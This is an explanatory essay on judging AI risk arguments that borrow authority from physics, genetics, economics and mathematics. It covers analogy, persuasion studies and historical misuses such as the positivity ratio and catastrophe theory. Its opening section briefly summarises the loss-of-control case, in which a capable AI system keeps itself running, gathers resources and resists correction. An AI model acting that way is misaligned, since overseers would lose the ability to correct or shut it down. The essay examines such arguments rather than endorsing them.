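# How non-specialists can judge AI risk arguments that borrow authority from other sciences

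## What it means to borrow authority from another science

Borrowed authority is the trust that a claim about one subject gains from the standing of a different science, or of a prominent figure in that science. It is common in the dispute over the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), where writers support forecasts about machines with thermodynamics, natural selection, the economics of trade and mathematical theorems. Most people who come across these forecasts are non-specialists, who have to judge them without training in AI or the science cited. A physicist reading an argument from economics is in the same position.

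The dispute concerns several dangers. According to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* lists the report's three categories: malicious use, from crime to biological and chemical risks; malfunctions, including a possible loss of control; and systemic risks, such as upheaval in the labour market. Loss of control is the most contested. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the usual reasoning, which is that people cannot specify exactly what they want from a system, that a system with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running and gather resources, and that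 a system far more capable than its makers could resist correction.

Some borrowed arguments are meant to alarm and others to reassure. AI Impacts, a research group that collects arguments about AI risk, lists a "second species argument". The argument is that humans came to dominate other animals through superior abilities, and AI will in effect be a species with abilities superior to ours, so it will dominate humans. A common reassuring argument is based on trade theory, in which two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at producing everything. The conclusion is that people will keep paid work alongside more capable machines.

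### The parts of a borrowed argument

Arguments of this kind have three parts. The source result is the law, theorem, model or finding that the writer takes from another field (the source science), together with the conditions under which it holds. The target claim is the conclusion about AI. The transfer claim is the premise that the AI case meets the conditions of the source result. In the argument from trade, the source result is a piece of textbook economics, the target claim is that people will keep paid work, and the transfer claim is that dealings between people and AI systems satisfy the textbook's assumptions. Writers often leave out the transfer claim, but without it a reader who accepts the source result may still have no reason to accept the target claim.

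The target claim also needs checking, because it is often loosely worded. Swoboda and colleagues found writers on both sides of the dispute using "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. An argument that supports a forecast of serious damage may not support a forecast of extinction.

Philosophers have studied reasoning from one subject to another mainly as analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who argued in 1785 that other planets might be inhabited. His reasons were that they orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does, and that several have moons. Mary Hesse suggested writing such arguments as a table with one column for each subject, so that the rows show the similarities and each column shows how the properties of one subject are related. Reid's argument is weak on how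 the properties are related, since he had little reason to think that moons or rotation had much to do with life.

Norton (2011), in *Analogy*, goes further and denies that similarity has any general power to support a conclusion. On this view, an inference from one system to another is good only if a particular fact about both systems warrants it. Galileo saw dark shapes on the Moon that looked and moved like the shadows of mountains on Earth, and inferred that the Moon has mountains. The inference was good because in both places light travels in straight lines and tall objects block it. The Moon also has depressions that look like seas, but this resemblance is misleading because the Moon's surface has no water to fill them. Norton's warranting fact is close to what the transfer claim asserts.

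In *Norton's material theory of analogy*, the philosopher Paul Bartha agrees with Norton that no universal formula sorts good analogies from bad, but argues that Norton's account works well only for a restricted class of cases and that general criteria still have a role. If Norton is entirely right, nobody can judge a borrowed argument without learning the particular facts, whereas Bartha's view gives non-specialists some general questions worth asking before they have learned them.

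### From heat to genes

A case in which the transfer works shows what the missing premise looks like when someone supplies it. In 1807 the French mathematician Joseph Fourier submitted to the Academy of Sciences an equation for the flow of heat through a solid. For a thin rod it reads

∂T/∂t = η ∂²T/∂x²

where T is the temperature, t the time, x the position along the rod, and η the thermal diffusivity, a property of the material. In words, a point on the rod warms up when its neighbours are on average hotter than it is, and warms faster the bigger the difference. The equation follows from two assumptions: heat flows from hot to cold at a rate proportional to the steepness of the temperature gradient, and no heat appears or vanishes on the way. Fourier also treated the conductivity and specific heat of the material as constant, which, as Narasimhan (2009), in *The dichotomous history of diffusion*,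 explains, is reasonable only over small ranges of temperature.

The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher applied the same mathematics to a gene. Fisher (1937), in *The Wave of Advance of Advantageous Genes*, considered a population spread along a line, such as a shore, in which a favourable mutation arises at one spot. Let p be the frequency of the new gene at each place. In every generation the young settle a short, random distance from their parents. Places where the gene is common therefore send out more copies than they receive, so the net flow runs from high p to low p in proportion to the gradient. Moving about neither creates nor destroys copies. These are Fourier's two assumptions, with copies of a gene in place of heat, and they give the same diffusion term:

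∂p/∂t = k ∂²p/∂x² + m p(1 − p)

Here k, half the mean squared distance that offspring move in a generation, replaces the thermal diffusivity. The last term represents natural selection, with m as the strength of the gene's advantage. Fourier's equation for the rod has no such term because heat does not multiply as genes do.

With that term, Fisher's gene advances as a wave at a steady speed of 2√(km), whereas heat released at one point spreads over a distance that grows only with the square root of time. If offspring typically settle one kilometre from their parents and the gene carries an advantage of 1 per cent, the wave moves about 140 metres per generation, or 1,400 kilometres in 10,000 generations. A gene with no advantage, which does spread as heat does, would typically get about 100 kilometres in the same time. Using Fourier's equation without the added term would therefore underestimate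 the advantageous gene's spread by a factor of fourteen.

The transfer works because biologists can state its conditions and check them. Offspring must move short distances compared with the width of the advancing front, with no preferred direction. The population must be evenly spread and large enough for p to vary smoothly. When a condition fails, the prediction can fail too. For example, forests recolonised land after the last ice age much faster than ordinary seed dispersal would allow, and ecologists could explain the speed only by adding rare long-distance journeys to the model.

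The diffusion equation can describe how genes spread even if genes don't resemble heat in other ways. Physicists can measure a metal's conductivity and specific heat separately. Narasimhan points out that random spreading has only one parameter, the variance, and nothing that corresponds to either property alone. He complains that scientists who carry the equation from field to field often focus on the shared mathematics and ignore such differences.

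### Five things a writer can borrow

Fisher borrowed a model. Writers on AI also borrow other things, and what they borrow affects how much a successful transfer would prove.

A theorem gives an argument the most support. Mathematicians have proved it from stated assumptions, so if the AI case meets all of them, the conclusion about AI is certain. If any assumption fails, the proof no longer applies. For example, the central limit theorem in its standard form says that the sum of many independent random quantities, all drawn from the same distribution with a finite variance, comes close to a bell curve. The quantities can be measurement errors or coin tosses. If they influence one another, their sum may still be close to a bell curve, but this theorem gives no reason to expect that.

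An empirical law is supported by measurements, so a claim that borrows the law's authority deserves only as much confidence as those measurements justify, and only within the range they cover. Applying the law outside that range is a new hypothesis. In 1887 the chemist Jacobus van 't Hoff found that molecules in a dilute solution exert pressure much as a gas does. In 1905 Albert Einstein assumed that the same law held for particles large enough to see under a microscope, and calculated how far they should wander in a given time, which observers could test.

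Models forecast what would happen if certain assumptions were true. If the assumptions are roughly true of AI, the forecast may be roughly right, though it takes data to determine how closely the assumptions must hold. Around 1900, Louis Bachelier used a diffusion equation to describe the prices of stock options. He first had to make assumptions about the randomness of stock prices, and the equation doesn't show whether those assumptions are true.

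An analogy usually establishes only that an idea deserves investigation. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and trials on animals and then on people confirmed this. The resemblance to morphine justified running the trials, which then provided the evidence that meperidine relieves pain. Some analogies are far stronger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes engineers who predict stresses in a planned structure by measuring water in a system of pipes. This works because the same equations govern both, which makes the case more like Fisher's than Reid's.

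Finally, a writer can borrow a speaker's reputation. The transfer claim is then that someone who has judged well in one field will judge well in another. If it holds, the listener has reason to be more confident in the target claim without learning anything about why it might be true. AI Impacts includes expert opinion among its ten arguments for existential risk, noting that the median members of groups such as AI researchers and forecasters often put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at about 0.4 to 5 per cent. It also gives a counterargument to the transfer claim, which is that most of these groups have not shown skill at forecasting and that none, as far as AI Impacts knows, has shown it for speculative events more than five years ahead.

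Writers do not always distinguish these kinds. Someone may cite a theorem and show only that AI resembles the theorem's subject in some respects, which is an analogy, but state the conclusion as confidently as if they had proved it.

### Judging the argument and judging the speaker

A non-specialist therefore faces two separate questions: whether the argument is sound, meaning that its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, and whether the person making it deserves belief. Different evidence bears on each, and even a highly credible person can make an unsound argument.

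For example, Charlesworth (2022), in *Fisher's historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, recounts that two Dutch biologists, the Hagedoorns, had argued that chance differences in which individuals become parents reduce a species' variation more than natural selection does. Fisher reviewed their book harshly and wrote that they "evidently lack the statistical knowledge" the question required. His own figure for the effect was a loss of variation at a rate of 1/(4n) per generation in a population of n individuals.

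The figure was wrong by a factor of two. Fisher had derived it using a diffusion equation, the first in genetics, to describe the random drift of gene frequencies from generation to generation. To simplify the calculation, he replaced the frequency p with an angle θ, defined by cos θ = 1 − 2p. He wrongly assumed that chance leaves the average of θ unchanged, as it does the average of p. The American geneticist Sewall Wright reached 1/(2n) by two other methods and struggled to see why Fisher's result differed. Fisher found the faulty assumption after they corresponded, and published the correction in 1930.

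A reader in 1922 who asked only whom to believe would sensibly have chosen Fisher and got a wrong number. Finding the error took someone who could redo the mathematics. Once Wright had his own result, an outsider could have seen that two capable people disagreed, but not which of them was right. The philosopher Alvin Goldman called this predicament the novice/2-expert problem.

### What follows when a transfer fails

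Fisher's slip made his argument unsound, but the corrected argument still supports his main conclusion, that chance alone removes variation from a large population extremely slowly. By his formula, a population of 10,000 would take 40,000 generations to fall to about 37 per cent of its original variation. By the corrected formula, it would take 20,000, which is still very slow.

If an argument shows that an outcome follows from certain conditions, and those conditions turn out not to hold, the argument no longer supports the outcome. The outcome may still come about in some other way. A person who gave some disaster a 5 per cent chance, raised it to 30 after hearing an argument, and then found that the transfer failed should go back to about 5, not to zero. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) lists holes in the standard case for existential risk and likewise warns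 that a gap in an argument is "not necessarily unfillable".

This applies equally to alarm and reassurance. One reply to the second species argument is that intelligence does not generally bring dominance among animals, since elephants are much cleverer than beetles and have not obviously dominated them. If the reply succeeds, the comparison with other species gives no reason to expect either that AI will dominate humans or that it will be harmless, and most of the other arguments on the AI Impacts list do not depend on the comparison. Swoboda and colleagues examine a popular argument from the opposite camp, that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI does now, partly by driving up hype and investment. They find no evidence that the talk caused the investment, and think it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT prompted both the investment and the worry. This weakens the argument, but some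 distraction may still occur by another route, and the finding has no bearing on how likely extinction is.

Sometimes a failed condition does count against the conclusion. Norton quotes Hesse on whether people living on Earth is a reason to expect people on the Moon. The Moon has no air to breathe, and that difference both undermines the comparison and would itself keep people from living there unaided. To show that a target claim about AI is false, and not merely unsupported, a critic likewise has to find a difference between AI and the source case and give evidence that the difference would prevent the outcome.

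## Why scientific language persuades people who cannot check it

Readers who cannot check a transfer claim may find an argument more impressive because it contains an equation or a law of physics. Psychologists have studied this effect by adding irrelevant scientific material to a text and asking people to judge the result. Because the material is irrelevant, someone who judged only the reasoning would have no cause to rate the text higher.

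### A meaningless equation

Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether people give research undeserved credit for containing mathematics. He recruited 200 American adults through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All said they had a postgraduate degree and experience reading research reports.

Each participant read the abstracts of two real papers, one on food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait and one on how a criminal record affects job applicants. Eriksson added a sentence to the end of one abstract, chosen at random. The sentence contained an equation, described as a mathematical model that "is developed to describe sequential effects". It came from an unrelated paper on reaction times, and neither abstract mentioned sequential effects or anything the symbols could stand for. Participants then scored the quality of each paper's research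 from 0 to 100.

On average, participants rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the one without it. Responses varied a great deal, and the effect was about a fifth of a standard deviation. The effect also depended on what participants had studied.

| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, natural science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
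| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |

The figures for science and medicine could easily be due to chance, but the other two figures could not. Participants who had read over 100 research reports favoured the equation at least as much as those who had read 10 to 100, so more practice in reading research did not make them less susceptible.

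Eriksson's explanation is that people without mathematical training could not evaluate the equation. The experiment did not test this, and people who choose science degrees may differ from others in ways besides their training. The explanation is also incomplete. People who cannot follow an equation could ignore it or mark the abstract down for being obscure, but on average these readers rated the abstract higher when it included the equation. Some arguments about AI contain equations, and readers without mathematical training could make the same mistake with them.

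### Irrelevant neuroscience

Deena Weisberg and colleagues published a similar experiment on brain science in 2008. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2008 experiment's design and gives one of its 18 items. The item concerns the "curse of knowledge", people's tendency to overestimate how many others know a fact that they know themselves. Someone who knows that Hartford is the capital of Connecticut might guess that 80 per cent of people know it when the true figure is 50.

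Weisberg and colleagues wrote a good and a bad explanation of each finding. The good explanation of the curse of knowledge was that people have trouble switching their point of view, and so project their own knowledge onto others. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. They also wrote a version of each explanation that added that brain scans point to frontal lobe circuitry involved in self-knowledge. The addition does not explain why people make the error, since any mental process involves some part of the brain.

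The explanations were either good or bad, and came with or without neuroscience, which makes four versions in what psychologists call a two-by-two design. This design lets researchers test whether people can tell a good explanation from a bad one and whether the neuroscience changes their ratings. The participants were 81 novices, 22 students taking a class in cognitive neuroscience and 48 neuroscience experts.

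All three groups preferred the good explanations. The novices and the students rated the bad explanations higher when irrelevant neuroscience was added. The experts did not, and they found the good explanations less satisfying when the neuroscience was included.

*Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* (Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, 2015) found, in a study of 322 people, that neuroscience and length each raised ratings of explanations independently. People may take length for quality, but the greater length of the versions with neuroscience does not fully explain their higher ratings.

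### How well the neuroscience finding has held up

Other psychologists have repeated the experiment many times with mixed results. Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which Elizabeth Bennett and Peter McLaughlin pooled the results of 60 experiments on laypeople from 28 publications. On average, irrelevant neuroscience raised participants' ratings by 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move a rating from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The average was 0.20 without eight outliers, and the true effect could be smaller still if researchers did not publish experiments that found no effect.

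The effect was 0.28 when experimenters asked how satisfying or how good an explanation was, or how well people felt they understood it, but only 0.09 when they asked whether people agreed with the material or found it convincing. Bennett and McLaughlin noticed this pattern after looking at the data, so it needs confirming. If it is right, irrelevant science mostly makes people feel that they understand something, and does much less to change what they believe. In one of the pooled experiments, neuroscience greatly increased people's sense of understanding a study but made them no better or worse at spotting its flaw.

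Pictures of brains seem to have almost no effect on how credible people find a science article. An early, much-cited experiment had suggested that they did, but in 2013 Robert Michael and colleagues combined that result with ten replications of their own and found that a brain image raised ratings by an average of only 0.07 points on a four-point scale.

In one of their own two studies, Väth and colleagues ran an online experiment that they had preregistered, meaning they published the plan in advance. The 430 participants ranged from people without a high school diploma to neuroscience professors, and they rated explanations from −3 to +3. Irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings mainly among people with less expertise, as in the 2008 study by Weisberg's team. Unlike that team, they did not find clear evidence that it helped bad explanations more than good ones. Good explanations scored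 0.89 on average and bad ones 0.20, a surprisingly small gap given that the bad ones explained nothing. Even some experts rated bad explanations +2 or +3.

In the other study, 887 biology and biochemistry students in a lecture course at the University of Göttingen rated versions of the curse-of-knowledge item between 2008 and 2022, on a scale from −2 to +2. Adding neuroscience lowered the average score of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and left that of the bad one close to zero. This does not overturn the earlier results, because the students had some training in a neighbouring science and the study used a single item. It also shows that small samples are unreliable here, since individual classes varied widely and a stable pattern appeared only after about 400 students.

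Expertise appears to protect people only within a fairly narrow area. Bennett and McLaughlin note that scientists from other fields also respond to irrelevant neuroscience, so a physicist reading about the brain may be nearly as susceptible to it as anyone else.

### Whether any more basic science will do

Neuroscience might appeal to people because it seems to explain the mind in terms of something more fundamental. If so, chemistry should also make explanations in biology more appealing, and physics should do the same for chemistry. The effect could then extend to the many borrowed arguments that support a claim about one subject with a science that seems more basic.

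In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor ordered six sciences, with social science at the top, followed by psychology, neuroscience, biology and chemistry, and physics at the bottom. They asked 259 people to rate explanations of findings from all six. Half the explanations included irrelevant information from the next science down or, for physics, about smaller particles or more basic forces. For example, an explanation of why male lizards bob their heads at other males might end with a remark about testosterone.

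Explanations with the extra information scored 1.26 on a scale from −3 to +3, compared with 1.04 for those without it. The difference between good and bad explanations was more than five times as large. When each science was analyzed separately, the effect of the extra information was statistically clear only for psychology, where the added material was neuroscience. In social science, explanations that included psychology scored lower than those without it.

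Later attempts to repeat the result have failed. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one by a Stanford University student. That attempt also failed to find a clear difference between good and bad explanations, which suggests that it was poor at detecting effects of any kind. The student did it for a ten-week graduate course. *Eleven years of student replication projects* (Boyce, Mathur and Frank, 2023) reports that only 49 per cent of the 176 projects analysed from that course succeeded. Many of the projects had small budgets and fewer participants than the original studies.

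*Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?* (Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues, 2025) poses a more serious challenge. It reports three preregistered experiments that used similar, and in some cases identical, materials but did not reproduce the effect. An earlier conference poster on the work, *The Effects of Reductive Explanations, Scientific Topic, and Political Attitudes* (Lonergan, Nagel and colleagues, 2023), adds that it made no difference whether the topic was politically charged or whether participants were conservative or liberal. There is therefore reasonable evidence that irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations of behaviour seem better to laypeople, but little evidence that irrelevant information from a more basic science generally does the same.

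### Easy texts and overconfidence

Plain writing can mislead readers too. *When science becomes too easy* (Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues, 2017) compared popular articles about medical research with articles for specialists. In the experiment, described in *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017), seventy-three German adults considered four health claims, such as whether eating chillies lowers blood pressure. For each claim, they imagined that a friend had asked them about it and then read a real article on the subject. Two of the articles came from the popular press and two were digests for experts.

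After reading a popular article, participants agreed more with the claim, felt more confident that they understood the issue and were less likely to say they needed to consult an expert. Scharrer's team think that jargon and detail remind readers how complicated a subject is, and that without them readers assume the subject is as simple as the article.

An earlier experiment removed most of the differences between popular and specialist articles other than difficulty. Participants read the same argument about a medical question, either with its technical terms or with everyday words in their place. The everyday version again made people more willing to rely on their own judgment. In a later experiment, Scharrer and colleagues (2021) found that easy texts increased this self-reliance only when the claim fitted what readers already believed.

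Warning people that language style affects how credible research seems has not helped much. In *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025) showed 179 university students animated summaries of psychology studies in either plain or academic language. The students found the plain versions more credible and felt better able to evaluate the research. Some had first watched a four-and-a-half-minute video explaining this bias, but this made no difference to their ratings.

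These results seem to conflict with those on equations and neuroscience, and the literature is divided. Salzmann and colleagues mention studies in which references and details of method made a text more credible. But the experiments also differed in design. Eriksson and Weisberg's team added a sentence or so of science to passages that laypeople could mostly follow, whereas Scharrer's team varied the difficulty of the whole text. A popular book that explains a law of physics in simple words might benefit from both effects, though these experiments did not test the combination.

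### An audience before and after a talk on AI risk

None of this research used arguments about AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) measured how such arguments affected the audience at a book talk at Harvard University in March 2026. The speaker was Nate Soares, who co-wrote both the study and the book under discussion, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, the study's other author and a physics teacher at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions.

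About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. For the main question, they chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60 per cent range to the 60–80 per cent range, but the mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and most people did not change their answer. The audience was already more worried than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey was 5 per cent.

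The people who knew least about the topic moved most. The table leaves out one attendee who had never heard of it.

| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

The bottom row is weak evidence because it covers only ten self-described experts, eight of whom did not change their answers. If each of the other two was equally likely to go up or down, there was a one in four chance that both would go down. The people who chose "expert level" also may not have worked on AI, since the question asked how much they had heard or read about the arguments.

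Confidence rose too, most among people with little prior familiarity. Those who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign of belief updating. But Scharrer's participants also grew more confident after reading simple articles, so a rise in confidence is weak evidence that someone has understood an argument.

The pattern of movement also does not show whether the newcomers learned something or just found a skilled speaker persuasive. If Soares's arguments are sound, newcomers should move most, because they are hearing them for the first time, and experts should move little, because they have already taken them into account. We should see the same pattern if the arguments contain a mistake that only experts can see. A talk arguing that AI is safe would also produce this pattern, except that newcomers would move down.

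The study had no control group, such as people who answered the survey twice without attending, so readers cannot tell how much of the change came from the event and how much from answering the same questions again. To separate learning from persuasion, researchers would also have to randomly assign some people to an equally polished talk with a known error in its main argument. If newcomers changed their views just as much after that talk, the change in newcomers' views at Harvard would be little evidence of whether the arguments they heard there were good.

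## Earlier cases of scientific ideas misused in other fields

The experiments on irrelevant equations and neuroscience measured how people rate a short text just after reading it. In published research, a misused idea from another field can last for years, even among specialists. One well-documented example is the "critical positivity ratio", a claim about how many positive emotions people need for each negative one.

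### The positivity ratio

In 2005 the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson and the consultant Marcial Losada claimed in *American Psychologist* that people flourish when their ratio of positive to negative emotions is between 2.9013 and 11.6346, and languish outside that range. They applied the lower limit to individuals, couples and groups of any size. Fredrickson wrote a popular book about the rounded ratio of 3 to 1, and by April 2013 scholars had cited the paper 322 times.

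The figures came from equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a simplified model of convection, the circulation of a fluid heated from below:

dX/dt = −σX + σY

dY/dt = rX − Y − XZ

dZ/dt = −bZ + XY

Each line gives the rate of change of X, Y or Z, calculated from the present values of all three. The constants σ, b and r describe the fluid and its flow. If r exceeds a critical value, σ(σ + b + 3)/(σ − b − 1), steady circulation becomes unstable and the flow fluctuates chaotically. A graph of the fluctuations looks like a butterfly.

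In the 1990s Losada studied 60 business teams of eight people. Observers behind one-way mirrors classified what the members said. In a 1999 paper he gave new meanings to the symbols in Lorenz's equations.

| Symbol | In Lorenz's fluid | In Losada's teams |
|---|---|---|
| X | Speed of circulation | Inquiry versus advocacy |
| Y | Temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid | Attention to others versus self |
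| Z | Distortion of the vertical temperature profile | Ratio of positive to negative remarks |
| r | Strength of the tendency to convection | Number of "nexi", or sustained links between members' behaviour |

A 2004 paper by Losada and Emily Heaphy added a formula for the positivity ratio, (r − i − 1)/b, where i is 16, the value from which they started their computer simulation, and b is 8/3. With σ set at 10, the critical value of r is 24.7368. Fredrickson and Losada equated flourishing with chaos, put 24.7368 into the formula and got a ratio of 2.9013.

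Brown, Sokal and Friedman (2013), in *The Complex Dynamics of Wishful Thinking*, list what a researcher must establish before using equations of this kind. The quantities must be precisely defined and change smoothly over time. Their rates of change must depend only on their present values, with little influence from chance or from anything outside the model. The researcher must then justify the particular equations and constants. As a shortcut, the researcher may guess the equations and show that they fit good data.

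None of Losada's three papers contains measurements of X, Y and Z changing over time or explains why the other conditions should hold. One of those conditions is that the rates of change depend only on present values, which would require people in a meeting to behave almost as if they had no memory of it.

Losada's case for these particular equations was also weak. He reasoned that because X and Y interact, their product must affect Z, but he did not explain why they should be multiplied or why other combinations should have no effect. He also pointed out that good teams worked in a "buoyant" atmosphere and poor ones in a "viscous" one, and that buoyancy and viscosity matter in fluids. Brown and colleagues remark that the same reasoning would imply that a "sparky" team should obey the physics of electrical discharge.

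The 2004 formula had a different fault. In the simulation of the best teams, Z ranged from about 10 to 50, but those teams' actual ratio of positive to negative remarks averaged 5.614. Losada and Heaphy stopped defining Z as that ratio. Instead, they calculated the ratio by subtracting 16, the starting value of Z, from a typical value of 31 and dividing by 8/3, which gave 5.625. They had no good reason for either operation. A simulation's starting value does not determine the size of its long-run fluctuations, so it has no place in the formula.

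Even someone who accepted all of this would have no reason to believe the threshold of 2.9013. Barry Saltzman chose σ = 10 in 1962 as a convenient illustration, and Lorenz and then Losada copied it. With σ = 16, the threshold would have been 4.17. If Losada had started his simulation from 15 instead of 16, it would have been 3.28. The upper limit of 11.6346 rested on another mistake, the belief that chaos ends when r reaches about 48. It continues, with orderly intervals, to at least r = 200.

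### Who found the fault, and what was withdrawn

Nick Brown first doubted the ratio in autumn 2011, when a teacher showed the butterfly graph in class. The Week's *This is what happens when you blow a celebrated theory wide open* describes him as a 50-year-old "computers man" studying psychology part-time at the University of East London. He contacted Harris Friedman, a psychologist, and Alan Sokal, a physicist whose book on the misuse of science he had read. Their critique appeared in July 2013, eight years after the paper it criticised and fourteen after Losada's first. Three researchers trying to build on Losada's work had noted in 2008 that the reasoning behind his equations was unclear, but they had not rejected it.

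Fredrickson (2013), in *Updated Thinking on Positivity Ratios*, did not defend the mathematics and said that she had "neither the expertise nor the insight" to do so on her own. She had therefore been a non-specialist in the source science, relying on Losada, her co-author on the original paper. Losada declined the journal's invitation to reply, though The Daily Tar Heel (2013) reported that he stood by his ratio.

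Fredrickson did defend the data. In one sample of 87 students, those who were flourishing had an average ratio of 3.2 and the others 2.3. In a second sample of 101, the averages were 3.4 and 2.1. Brown's team did not dispute that a higher ratio tends to go with a better life, but these averages do not show a threshold at 2.9. They would look much the same if wellbeing improved steadily as the ratio rose.

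A formal correction withdrew the 2005 paper's "modeling element" and "model-based predictions", but not the rest of the paper. According to Discover magazine, the model had taken up about two thirds of the text. In *The Persistence of Wishful Thinking* (2014), Brown, Sokal and Friedman replied that Fredrickson's remaining evidence did not establish a tipping point either. The attempt to apply fluid dynamics to emotions had failed completely, but the simpler claim that positive emotions benefit people had never depended on it.

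### Shannon's warning about information theory

Sometimes a founder of the source science raises the alarm. In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published a theory of communication that measures how much information a source of messages produces. If the possible messages have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average information per message, in bits, is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

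A fair coin produces one bit of information per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten produces only 0.47 bits, because its results are easier to guess. Shannon's formula applies to a set of possible messages with definite probabilities, and the result doesn't depend on what the messages mean. He called the quantity entropy, a word borrowed from physics that also appears in arguments about AI.

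Information theory soon became fashionable. *TMI*, a chapter from a biography of Shannon, describes a long feature on it in the December 1953 issue of *Fortune*. Psychologists, economists and biologists took up its vocabulary. In 1955 Louis de Rosa, an engineer, asked in an editorial how far the field should spread, and Shannon answered in 1956 with a short article, "The Bandwagon". Noll's *Claude E. Shannon* quotes Shannon's judgment that the theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments".

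Shannon expected some ideas from information theory to prove useful in other fields, but he objected that people were borrowing its terms without doing the research. He wrote that the core of the theory is mathematics, but that whether a human being ever behaves like an ideal decoder has to be tested by experiment.

Some psychologists were already doing such experiments. In 1952 William Hick found that people take longer to react when they have more signals to choose between, and that the delay grows roughly in proportion to Shannon's measure of information. Later experiments showed that long practice can greatly reduce this effect, a limit that no one could have derived from the mathematics.

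"The Bandwagon" came eight years after the theory and did not refute any particular study. Shannon had no special authority on psychology or economics, but he did not need it to say what a psychologist or an economist would have to prove. Noll also quotes a reply by Shannon's colleague John Pierce that nonsense written about information theory does not make the theory nonsense.

### The dispute over catastrophe theory

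Catastrophe theory became a similar fashion in the 1970s, but its critics named names. The French mathematician René Thom developed it and Christopher Zeeman, of the University of Warwick, did most to apply it. It describes systems in which a gradual change in conditions causes a sudden jump. One can picture a ball resting in a valley while the landscape slowly changes shape. In the most popular version, the cusp, the height of the landscape at position x is

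V(x) = x⁴/4 − bx²/2 − ax

where a and b are the conditions that change, called controls. Suppose b is 3 and the ball lies in the left-hand of two valleys. As a rises, the ball creeps to the right until a reaches 2. The valley then disappears and the ball drops from x = −1 to x = 2. Lowering a slightly will not bring it back, since the right-hand valley lasts until a falls to −2.

According to Thom's theorem, under certain conditions, such jumps come in only seven basic types in systems with up to four controls. *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (Rosser, 2003) explains that the system must have a potential function, a quantity like V that it always tends to reduce, and that time cannot be one of the controls. Many people thought the theorem could explain sudden change of every kind, and many applications ignored one condition or the other.

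Zeeman's model of the 1972 disturbances at Gartree Prison in England was among the most criticised uses of catastrophe theory. Its control variables were "alienation", which he measured by adding up punishments and segregation, and "tension", which he measured by "sickness plus governor's applications plus welfare visits". He fitted a cusp to the resulting points. Critics called the variables arbitrary and the statistics improper, and Rosser, who is sympathetic to the theory, thinks they were mostly right.

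The mathematicians Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann published the main attack on applied catastrophe theory in *Nature* in 1977, five years after Thom's book on catastrophe theory. Another mathematician, John Guckenheimer, had already raised the problem about time in 1973. *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (Sussmann and Zahler, 1978) examined a model of how wars break out and concluded that its catastrophes merely restated the fact that sudden changes happen.

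Defenders replied that the critics were rejecting sound uses of the theory along with the bad ones. Zahler and Sussmann had accepted uses in physics and engineering, where physical laws supply the equations. The two critics also argued that some surface can be fitted to any set of points, so local data can never confirm the whole shape. Rosser answers that this objection would apply equally to every other nonlinear statistical model. He also lists sound applications, including models of regional trade that meet all the mathematical conditions and a study of how to fish for trout in the Great Lakes without causing a collapse. In 1983 Thom conceded that the main criticism of the models' practical use was "in essence well founded", but he defended the theory as a way of understanding and classifying.

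The critics of catastrophe theory won so thoroughly that economists began to avoid the name, and some now use the mathematics without mentioning the theory. The science writer John Horgan later cited the theory's fall as a reason to distrust chaos theory and complexity theory. This is the reverse of borrowed authority, because it counts one theory's bad reputation against others although nobody has shown that they share a fault.

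### The Sokal hoax and the defence of metaphor

Alan Sokal was known for a hoax before he worked on the positivity ratio. In 1996 the cultural studies journal *Social Text* published his article arguing that quantum gravity supported progressive politics. Sokal announced almost at once, in another magazine, that it was a parody. One footnote connected liberal politics with mathematicians' axioms of "equality" and "choice", although the only connection is the words themselves.

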